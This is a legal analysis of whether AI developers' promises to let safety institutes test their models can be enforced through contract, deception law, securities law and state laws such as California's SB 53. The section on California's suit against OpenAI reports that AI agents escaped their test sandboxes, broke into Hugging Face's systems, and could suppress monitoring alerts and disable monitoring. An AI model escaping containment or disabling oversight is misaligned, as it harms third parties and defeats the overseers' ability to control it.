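American law sometimes protects people who relied on a promise that never became a contract, under a doctrine called promissory estoppel. The standard statement of the doctrine is section 90 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law by a private body of judges, professors and practitioners. Under section 90, a promise is binding if the person who made it should reasonably have expected it to lead someone to act or refrain from acting, it did so, and injustice can be avoided only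 by enforcing the promise. The court may limit the remedy as justice requires.

Suppose a developer tells CAISSI that it will send its next model for two months of tests. CAISSI hires six specialists and rents computing power, but the developer releases the model without sending it. CAISSI would have a plausible claim, though a court might well award only the money CAISSI had wasted. If CAISSI had made no preparations, it would probably have no claim. The law is narrower here than Scanlon's account of morality, on which a man who was promised that his embarrassing secret would be kept can complain if the promise is broken, even if he did nothing in reliance on it.

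Section 90 also covers reliance by third persons, but the public would probably find it hard to use. If a legislature dropped a bill because developers had promised to consult voluntarily, somebody would have to prove that the promise was the reason, and lobbying or a shortage of votes might explain the decision just as well. Relying on a policy is also less reasonable when the developer has reserved the right to change it.

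Promissory estoppel also can't be used to enforce a promise that is already part of an enforceable contract. The trial judge had found SIGA liable on this ground as well, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed that finding because a fully enforceable contract already contained the promise, according to Justia's *Siga Technologies, Inc. v. Pharmathene, Inc*. The doctrine is even weaker in England, where it generally works only as a defence.

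### Claims by people outside the contract

If a developer signs a contract with an institute, a member of the public might want to enforce it, especially if the institute will not. American law allows this only for an intended beneficiary, meaning someone to whom the parties meant to give a right to performance. A person who would merely have benefited from the contract cannot enforce it.

*Doe v. Wal-Mart* shows how hard that test can be to meet. In 1992 Wal-Mart wrote a code of labour standards and put it into its contracts with foreign suppliers. Workers at suppliers' factories in China, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Swaziland and Nicaragua sued Wal-Mart in 2005. They alleged that the suppliers often broke the code, that Wal-Mart knew it, and that only 8% of its audits in 2004 were unannounced. They relied on a sentence stating that Wal-Mart "will undertake affirmative measures, such as on-site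 inspection", to implement and monitor the standards.

The federal appeals court assumed that these allegations were true and still ruled against the workers. Judge Gould (2009), in *Doe v. Wal-Mart*, read the sentence as reserving a right to inspect, not as a promise to inspect. The paragraph, headed "Right of Inspection", set out consequences for a supplier that broke the code but none for Wal-Mart if it failed to monitor. Since Wal-Mart had not promised the suppliers that it would monitor them, the workers had no such promise to enforce. They also argued that the suppliers' own promises were for their benefit. The court answered that the suppliers had made those promises to Wal-Mart, so the promises could not impose a duty on it.

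Wal-Mart's position in this case was closer to an overseer's than to a developer's. It had the right to inspect the suppliers, whose conduct was in question, and the workers were in a position like the public's with AI. The decision therefore suggests that the public could not sue an institute for failing to test a model that its agreement allowed it to test. The court also held that the inspections Wal-Mart had carried out were gratuitous and created no duty to protect the workers, so testing a few models would probably not give an institute a duty to test every model. A claim against the developer remains more open, because the developer would have made the promise.

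The court's reading of the sentence is nonetheless a warning for anyone who drafts a developer's promise, because the word "will" looks like a commitment but was not enough here. A court could easily read an agreement the same way if it is headed "Voluntary cooperation" and sets out consequences for the institute if it leaks secrets, but none for the developer if it withholds a model. American courts are also wary of letting individuals enforce contracts with a government, since nearly every such contract benefits the public in some way. English law is simpler in principle. A 1999 statute lets an outsider enforce a term if the contract says so, and in some cases if the term is meant to benefit that person, but commercial contracts routinely exclude this right.

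### What an overseer loses by not being asked

Even an overseer with a valid contract may recover very little in damages. Damages for breach of contract aim to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had performed. If the developer had performed, the overseer would have received a model, spent money on testing it and sent back an opinion that the developer was free to ignore. The breach may therefore have saved the overseer money.

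In a 1932 English case that Lord Ackner quotes, Lord Wright thought that a contract to negotiate could exist in theory, but that damages for breaking it might be "nominal", a token sum, unless the lost opportunity had some appreciable value. Damages were also an obstacle in the airline cases. Judge Hovland would have dismissed the passengers' claim for lack of damages even if they had read the policy. In the JetBlue case, the judge was willing to assume a contract, but the passengers lost because they could not show a loss that contract law compensates.

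SIGA is the main exception. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed PharmAthene to claim the profits it had expected from the licence if it could show that the parties would have reached a deal had SIGA negotiated in good faith. The trial court later awarded $113 million, and the Supreme Court upheld the award in 2015 with one judge dissenting, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Negotiation in Good Faith* (2016).

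To use this reasoning, an overseer would have to prove what it would have advised, that the developer would have followed the advice, and that the overseer would have gained financially as a result. The second point is difficult to prove because the developer could have refused. The third is the main obstacle for a public institute, because the benefit of a safer model goes to everyone else. A commercial party can show a financial loss much more easily. An evaluator that loses a paid contract can claim its fee, and Microsoft could have pointed to its share of OpenAI's revenue if OpenAI had bypassed the expert panel in their contract. The parties can also avoid having to prove the loss by agreeing in advance on a sum for each breach.

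The overseer could instead ask the court to order the consultation. Courts in both countries normally order performance only when money would be an inadequate remedy. That helps the overseer, which has lost no money and can hardly buy a substitute for seeing the model before release. But judges are reluctant to order cooperation that they would have to supervise. A court could order a developer to hand over a model and wait 30 days, but it could not sensibly order the board to keep an open mind, and a developer that consulted only because a judge ordered it to would probably pay little attention to the reply.

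The most useful order would therefore forbid the release until the developer had completed the promised steps. To get it, the overseer would have to learn of the planned release in time, apply within days and persuade a judge that the benefit of the delay outweighed the harm to the developer. Such an order loses much of its value once the model is released. If the developer has let anyone download the model, no court can recall the copies. The overseer might then get only a declaration that the developer broke its promise, as Argentina did in the pulp mill case.

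### A founding promise and a time limit

The largest lawsuit so far over an AI developer's early promises ended without a decision on whether those promises were binding. Elon Musk gave $38 million to OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, arguing that they had turned a charity into a business. His main claim was breach of charitable trust, the duty to use donated property for the charitable purpose it was given for. Goldman (2026) explains in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the judge and jury had to decide whether the founders' communications with Musk had created such a trust and, if so, whether the defendants had violated it.

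After a three-week trial in Oakland, the jury took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (Murray and Andhov, 2026) also mentions a claim about a founding contract, which news reports of the verdict do not list. With or without that claim, the ruling is no authority on whether informal statements by an AI company's founders can create a legal duty, because the court did not decide that question. OpenAI's lawyer called the decision "substantive" because, in his view, Musk had saved up his claims to use against a competitor. That may explain the delay, but not whether the promises were binding. Musk's lawyer said after the verdict that he planned to appeal.

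Musk had three years to sue over the alleged breach of trust, and the parties disputed when that period began. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that he dated the breach, or at least his knowledge of it, to 2023, when a $10 billion investment by Microsoft removed the caps on investors' profits. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Developers often change their commitments in stages like these, and a promise to consult could weaken the same way, from testing every model to testing only the major ones to sending a summary. If an overseer waits for an unmistakable breach before suing, the time limit may already have started to run at an earlier change that it did not challenge.

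## When a broken public promise is unlawful deception

The passengers who sued Northwest Airlines over its privacy policy lost their contract claim partly because they had not read the policy. Deception law, which forbids businesses to mislead the public, applies to what a company tells its customers, whether or not anyone read it, accepted an offer or gave something in return. It is therefore the most obvious way to enforce a promise that a developer calls voluntary.

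*Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, by a lawyer at the American firm Kelley Drye, applies this argument to the commitments that seven companies gave the White House in July 2023. Advocacy groups and some members of Congress had welcomed the commitments but asked for enforceable rules. The lawyer replied that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, could already enforce the commitments. It can act against a company that breaks a promise to consumers, whether made in a privacy policy, blog post or speech, and this includes a promise to follow a voluntary code. For example, no American company had to join Safe Harbor or Privacy Shield, two programmes for transferring Europeans' personal data to the United States, but the FTC brought numerous cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with them. On this argument,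 a company that chooses to make a promise may not mislead people about whether it is keeping it.

### What the FTC has to show

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC explained how it understands "deceptive" in its Policy Statement on Deception of 1983, which has three elements:

1. A representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers. The FTC need not prove that it actually misled anyone, or that the company meant it to.
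2. The consumers in question are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The representation is **material**, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers buy or how they use it.

The FTC's 2004 case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course, shows how the elements of deception apply to a promise. Gateway promised on its website not to sell, rent or lend customers' personal information without their explicit consent. In 2003 it began renting that information to marketers, including the age ranges and sex of customers' children. Later that year it rewrote the policy to allow this and kept renting information parents had supplied under the old one. The FTC charged Gateway with deception for breaking the original promise and with unfairness for applying the new policy to data it had already collected. Parents could reasonably take the promise literally,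 and it would have mattered to anyone deciding whether to provide a child's information.

Gateway settled and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. As Kelley Drye concedes, most of the FTC's privacy cases end in settlements, so judges have tested the theory less often than the number of cases suggests.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek heavy penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook settled a privacy case with the FTC in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion over allegations that it had broken the resulting order. A developer that falsely claimed to consult an institute might pay nothing at first, but an FTC order could forbid it to misrepresent its consultations again, and any later false claim could be very expensive.

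### Applying the elements to a promise to consult

Suppose a developer's website states, "We give the UK AISI every major model to test before release." This is a factual claim about the company's practice, and it is false if the developer skipped the institute for its last major model. "We hope to work closely with governments" expresses a hope, and it is hard to think of conduct that would make it false. Breaking a promise about the future does not prove that the developer was lying when it made the promise, but a reasonable reader would assume that the developer intended to keep it and had some means of doing so. A promise to give the institute future models would therefore be misleading from the day it appeared if the developer had never contacted the institute and had no plans to.

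Careful wording protects a developer less under deception law than under contract law. Kelley Drye notes that the FTC looks at the "net impression" on an ordinary consumer. A disclaimer like the one that saved Delta Air Lines from a contract claim may therefore not help a developer whose advertisements give the opposite impression. Under the same approach, a developer could break the law even if it kept its promise. Many readers who learn that a company "consulted a government institute" will assume that the institute was satisfied. If the institute had advised against the release, leaving that out could be deceptive.

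Under the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a company can mislead consumers by breaking a commitment in a code of conduct it has undertaken to follow. The commitment must be firm and verifiable, not aspirational. The company must also have told consumers that it is bound by the code, and the breach must be likely to affect a consumer's decision. A promise to give an institute 30 days with each new model could be firm enough, unlike a promise to "engage" with experts.

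Materiality is harder to judge. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about health or safety are material, but a company can rebut the presumption. A developer could argue that people choose a chatbot for its price and quality and have never heard of the UK AISI. That is probably true of most individual subscribers, though a hospital or a bank may well ask who tested a model before it buys access. Developers have also weakened this argument by saying that they make such commitments to build trust, because a company would find it awkward to tell a judge that customers do not care about something it publicised to win their confidence.

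Even if the promise is material to customers, the law protects them as customers, and the victim of a cyber attack carried out with a model may never have bought anything from the developer or seen its website. A confidential testing agreement is not a representation to consumers, so a developer can break one without deceiving them unless it has advertised the agreement.

A developer can also drop its promise if it announces the change first, because the old wording then misleads nobody who has seen the announcement. Gateway's change was unlawful mainly because the company already held the children's details and kept using them. For a promise to consult about future models, the closest parallel, though an inexact one, is a customer who paid for a year's access because of the promise and cannot get out of the contract. Quietly editing the web page is riskier than announcing the change, since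 people who read the old version may go on believing it. Deception law can therefore make a developer disclose that it has stopped consulting, but can rarely make it continue.

### Who may sue, and whether they will

Neither private individuals nor the overseer that the developer failed to consult can sue under the FTC Act. But US states' consumer protection laws give their attorneys general what Kelley Drye calls "virtually identical authority", and many of these laws also allow private suits. In California, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property through the deception, which would exclude nearly everyone who was merely disappointed by a developer.

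Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026 under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, mainly over ChatGPT's alleged harm to its users. By mid-November, at least eight states had sued over such harms, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In August, Alabama opened an investigation into a hacking incident that occurred during OpenAI's tests. The investigation will examine whether the company broke the state's deceptive practices law, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

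None of these cases is known to concern a broken promise to consult. Attorneys general have had visible harm to investigate, and juries understand an injury to a teenager more easily than a developer's failure to meet with a testing institute. A state would most likely include a broken promise to consult as an additional allegation in a suit about more serious wrongdoing.

### The White House accord

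The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has been the main subject of this argument since the 2023 commitments. Its full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". President Trump signed the single page with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The National Law Review describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and deployment. The risks named include cyber attacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems.
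2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company is fixing the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the auditors' reports and ensures that the company deals with the problems.

The accord imposes no penalty and puts no agency in charge of compliance. It also does not specify who counts as independent, what the auditor must test or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. The National Law Review concludes that a company faces no legal consequence for failing to comply. But the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests that the FTC could punish companies that break the commitments because they are public, and that the government has in this way "carved out a method to secure enforcement".

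Failing to comply with the accord is not unlawful in itself, but letting customers believe that one complies may be. A signatory that openly withdrew would therefore face no deception claim over its later conduct, while one that hired no auditor but kept advertising its commitment to the accord could easily face one. The FTC would have a stronger case if the company had repeated the commitment on its own website, as some of the companies did in 2023, because a document signed with a president is not obviously addressed to consumers.

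Some layers suit such a claim better than others. Whether controls are "robust" is a matter of opinion, and the Cato Institute asks who would decide. It is much easier to establish whether a company has an internal team, an external auditor and a board committee. But the accord, as these two commentaries describe it, does not require the company to consult any of them before it releases a model. The auditor checks the controls, possibly months later, and the board committee deals with the auditor's findings. A developer could therefore comply with all four layers without consulting anyone outside management about any release.

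Companies' later statements about the accord may matter more than the accord itself. The National Law Review points out that the public may have to take the companies' word on whether they passed their audits. A deception claim would be much stronger against a statement such as "An independent auditor found that our controls work" than against the accord's own text, because the statement asserts a fact, a business customer would care about it, and the FTC could demand the auditor's report.

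The Cato Institute also worries that the accord leaves the government too free to choose its sanctions. It asks whether a good audit protects a company from a lawsuit, and whether the government might use export controls to keep a model off the market. Deception law constrains the government somewhat, because the FTC has to prove its case and a company can appeal. It also does not apply to a new developer that never signed the accord and has made no promise of its own. Export controls have neither limit, so a government that wanted to enforce the accord might prefer them.

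### The FTC's inquiry

The day after the signing, a senior FTC official confirmed an investigation into possible unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The investigation had already been under way for months, according to earlier press reports cited in Keith's *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (2026), so the timing of the confirmation doesn't show that the FTC was preparing to police the accord. Because the safety incidents that prompted the investigation also predated the accord, any promises the companies broke in those incidents must have been older ones.

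On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports from an unnamed source that each is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents on security incidents and safeguards. The FTC also wants marketing materials, which it would need to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. It plans to compel senior executives to answer questions and to send demands to third-party AI organisations. If those organisations include outside evaluators, they could tell the FTC when a developer asked for their views and how much it let them see.

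As of 1 October the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation, and such investigations can take years. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a body that Trump set up to deal with the AI companies. That role may give the FTC better information, but it also involves the official who decides whether to sue over a broken promise in the administration's other negotiations with the same companies. He might accept a concession in those negotiations instead of suing.

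### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit parent, and OpenAI Group PBC, the business, in San Francisco Superior Court. His office had made an agreement with OpenAI over its restructuring in 2025. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

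Bonta makes one claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and another that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, roughly an interference with rights shared by a whole community. Both claims rest on law that is older and much broader than California's rule against false statements about safety frameworks.

According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. It also described robust monitoring and secure "sandboxes" (isolated environments) strong enough to keep its models from doing damage outside. Attorney General Bonta alleges that these statements misled customers and the public because OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing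 despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs, weeks before the attack, that agents had already escaped.

Some of these statements are easier to prove false than others. "Constant oversight" is close to a plain factual claim, and records of who was watching the tests should show whether it was true. OpenAI can argue that "robust" is only an opinion, but a company that knew its monitoring had failed repeatedly would have trouble defending even that. No judge could sensibly decide whether OpenAI's "first commitment is to build AI in service of humanity", as Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, once wrote. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) includes the line in its background to the case.

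According to the Associated Press, Bonta also cites OpenAI's report in early October that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The report does not prove that OpenAI knew of the weakness when it made its assurances. But under the Unfair Competition Law, California only has to show that those assurances were likely to deceive the public, not that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone.

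Another dispute is over how much OpenAI has disclosed. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that the larger number counts cases OpenAI itself reported, not confirmed cyber attacks. The gap would support a deception claim only if OpenAI had led people to believe that the 27 were all or nearly all of the incidents.

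OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the company cites the technical report it published, the independent report it commissioned, its stronger safeguards and its notices to the organisations affected. OpenAI also denies stonewalling the investigation and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports. Most of this describes what OpenAI did after July. It may persuade a judge that a strict order is unnecessary, but it does not answer the allegation that the earlier assurances were false. The fact that competitors had the same problem would not be a defence either, unless OpenAI's customers knew about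 it.

California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance. It also asks for restitution of money or property that OpenAI obtained improperly, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total penalty depends almost entirely on what counts as a violation. If the court counted one violation by each of the two defendants for each of 80 incidents, the penalty would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But courts can count misleading communications as violations too. A California appeals court did so in 2022, when it upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

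Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could lead to an order that OpenAI improve its monitoring and other safeguards, and to a fuller account of what happened, through the documents that each side must give the other before trial. Myrow adds that the fuller account may not emerge if the parties settle. In a case about a promise to consult, those documents could matter more than the penalty, because internal emails would show whether the developer asked its overseer in time and what the overseer replied, which outsiders seldom know.

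The nuisance claim does not depend on anything OpenAI promised. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, and it could have made that argument against a company that had published nothing about safety. Under deception law, a developer that promises to consult an institute for 30 days before every release takes on a legal risk that a vaguer or more secretive competitor avoids, so its lawyers may well advise it to promise less. A successful nuisance claim would give developers some reason to be careful however little they promise.

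### Investors

Investors in a developer may have a claim where its customers do not. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Rule 10b-5 prohibits false statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities, whether privately or on a stock exchange. Investors who bought on an exchange often need not show that they read the statement, because courts may presume that the share price reflected it. But investors must prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, which the FTC need not do.

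Companies often defend themselves by arguing that the statement was only an aspiration. Hewlett-Packard had published a code of business conduct, and its chief executive, Mark Hurd, had publicly stressed the importance of ethical standards after an earlier scandal. In 2010 Hurd resigned when an investigation found that he had broken the code, including by filing inaccurate expense reports. The share price fell and shareholders sued. In *Retail Wholesale & Department Store Union Local 338 Retirement Fund v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), the federal appeals court that covers California upheld the dismissal of the case. The judges reasoned that a code of conduct is inherently aspirational and that Hewlett-Packard had never claimed that all its staff obeyed it. They also reasoned that a ruling for the shareholders could turn almost any misconduct at a company with a code into securities fraud.

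A developer would surely cite this case if investors sued over its safety framework. Much of a typical framework resembles a code of conduct, since it describes how the company thinks it should behave. The defence is weaker for a sentence such as "the UK AISI tested this model for four weeks before release", which is a factual claim about a past event. A promise to consult about future models falls between the two, and investors would probably need evidence that the company had already decided not to keep the promise when it made it.

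Investors must also show that the falsehood caused their loss, usually because the share price dropped when the truth came out. News that a developer had skipped a consultation might not lower the price, and the price might even rise if skipping it let the company release a profitable model sooner. The SEC can bring a case without proving loss, but private investors would probably have to wait until an unexamined model did enough damage to hurt the company.

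## Laws that make published safety frameworks binding

Deception law protects customers, and a developer can usually avoid liability by announcing that it has stopped consulting. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that deal with safety frameworks directly. These laws require the largest developers to write and publish their own frameworks, and the state can penalise them for departing from those frameworks or making false statements about them. The state does not have to show that anyone bought a product, relied on the framework or lost money.

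### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps make weapons of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyber attack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

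The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics. One is "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks" and to assess whether its safeguards work. The law requires the developer only to describe its approach, not to use third parties. A company that wrote "we decide case by case whether to involve outsiders" would probably meet this requirement. When a developer releases a new model, it must also publish a report that summarises, among other things, "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". If no outsider was involved, the developer must say so in the report.

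SB 53 therefore lets the developer set all the terms of a promise to consult, including what triggers the duty and how long the overseer has to reply. But once the developer sets those terms in its framework, the promise is much easier to enforce than under contract law. Suppose a framework states that the UK AISI will receive every major model 30 days before release, and the developer gives it only five. To prove a violation, California's attorney general would need little more than the published framework and the dates when the institute received the model and the developer released it. If the developer's report on the model also claimed that the institute had the full 30 days, that would be a separate violation, because the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable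 in the circumstances.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so the UK AISI could complain to him but could not bring the case itself. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just meets the revenue threshold and a far smaller share for the largest developers. SB 53 does not mention court orders to stop a release, but it leaves remedies under other laws intact, so the attorney general might obtain one under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices.

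Developers may also change their frameworks without anyone's consent, though they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A developer could therefore drop its promise to consult on Monday, release a model on Tuesday without consulting anyone, and publish the new framework four weeks later. The attorney general could argue that the developer still had to comply with the version on its website. Courts must interpret the law liberally, which would support that argument, but the text does not settle the point.

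### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended act, as published by the New York State Senate, uses the same words as SB 53 to require large developers to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework. The topics the framework must cover are also much the same, and the law firm Wiley lists third-party assessments among them in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

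New York differs from California mainly in having a regulator. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the state's Department of Financial Services has broad authority to make rules and enforce the act. The department might use that authority to specify what a developer must disclose about outside testing. No California agency has a comparable general power under SB 53.

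Both states considered requiring audits. An earlier version of SB 53, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 to check whether they followed their own safety protocols. A California Assembly committee explained that the late date would give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The legislature removed the requirement before passing the bill. New York's legislature did pass an audit requirement, but it was removed during months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

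Illinois kept the audit requirement in its law, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes it as the only AI law in the United States that requires third-party audits. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, though the developer may require it to read them on the premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied and explain any material deviations. The act as passed also sets 1 January 2028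 as the starting date for the duty to have a framework, although DLA Piper treats only the audit as delayed until 2028.

An auditor of this kind could find out whether a developer kept a promise to consult, which outsiders can rarely do. It could compare when the institute received the model with when the developer released it, and check what the developer did with the institute's reply. But the audit is annual, so it may come many months after the release. It also measures compliance with the law and the developer's own framework, so a company whose framework promises no consultation can pass without consulting anyone.

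The state may see less than the auditor does. The developer chooses what to redact from the published report, for example to protect trade secrets, and sends the same redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. But the act exempts unredacted reports held by the state from freedom of information requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some. The attorney general could presumably demand an unredacted report in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue.

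The European Union's AI Act relies less on the developer's own promise. It directly requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet those duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, while Meta refused.

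Signatories of the Code commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. The two main exceptions are when a model is about as safe as one the developer has already assessed, and when the developer searched properly for evaluators but found none. This commitment is firmer than what SB 53 or the RAISE Act requires, but developers still choose and pay their evaluators and do not need their approval.

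The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand information and evaluate a model itself, and the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, which none of the three state laws provides for. However, the Commission can fine providers only for breaching the Act, not the Code, so a signatory that skipped an outside evaluation could still argue that it had met its legal duty another way.

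| Law | Outside review | Who enforces | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Disclosed only | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Disclosed only | Attorney general; Department of Financial Services | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from January 2028) | Annual audit of compliance required; model testing disclosed only | Attorney general | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
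| EU, AI Act with Code of Practice (enforced since August 2026) | Outside evaluation expected of Code signatories, with exceptions | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state laws may not last in their present form. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that an executive order by President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that hinder a "minimally burdensome national standard". SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

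### Whether enforcement makes developers promise less

The main objection to these laws, as to deception law, is that they reward developers for promising less. If a company's lawyers replace "we will give the institute each major model" with "we may seek the views of outside experts", the company can carry on as before without the legal risk. Developers had less reason to word their early frameworks cautiously, because breaking a promise then risked little more than embarrassment.

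This objection may be just as strong despite the low penalties. A million-dollar penalty is unlikely to persuade a large developer to delay a profitable release, but the developer's lawyers also have to consider the investigation, the internal emails it might uncover and the publicity. The law could therefore affect how lawyers draft a framework more than how executives act on it.

A developer's framework must still cover third parties. The developer also has to publish any material weakening of the framework and give a reason, so journalists and customers can compare the new text with the old one and with competitors' frameworks. An accurate weak promise also has some value, because legislators who know that consultation is optional can decide whether to require it. A strong promise that the developer does not intend to keep may convince them that no law is needed.

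A law can also set minimum requirements. A developer in Illinois cannot avoid the annual audit through the wording of its framework, and a signatory of the EU Code must do more than describe its approach to outside evaluators. The objection is strongest where the law requires only a description, as California's and New York's laws do for outside testing.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI is the best test of the objection because it has one framework from before SB 53 and another written to comply with it. The current version of the older framework, the Preparedness Framework, dates from April 2025. In it, OpenAI says it will work with third parties to evaluate its models and stress-test its safeguards, but only if it judges that a release warrants such testing and if suitable outside testing is available.

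In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, designed to meet "the baseline legal requirements" of various laws. OpenAI presents it as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework that the EU Code requires. The section on outside experts begins "We may solicit and obtain input" and also uses "may" for its examples, such as independent evaluators and stress tests of safeguards.

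Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, calls the new framework a "watered-down version" of the old one. It notes that OpenAI can be penalized under SB 53 for breaking the new framework, and argues that the weaker text casts serious doubt on the company's commitment to whatever it left out. Besides the change on third parties, the coalition says the new framework omits the promise to stop further development of a model that reaches a "critical" level of capability. It adds that the Preparedness Framework applies to models used inside the company, while the new one mostly covers models released to others.

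When it announced the new framework in May, before this criticism appeared, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. On this account, OpenAI has added a document for regulators and kept its more ambitious policy.

Both readings are partly right. The critics somewhat exaggerate the change on third parties, because the older promise to use outside testing was always conditional. OpenAI could break it only by deciding that a release warranted outside testing, having testers available and then not using them. But that would still be a breach, and internal records could prove it. Under the new wording, OpenAI could decide that outside testing was essential, skip it and still comply. OpenAI also does not explain in its reply why, if it intends to work with third parties, it would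 leave the commitment out of the document that California can enforce. The obvious explanation is legal caution, as one would expect from the objection.

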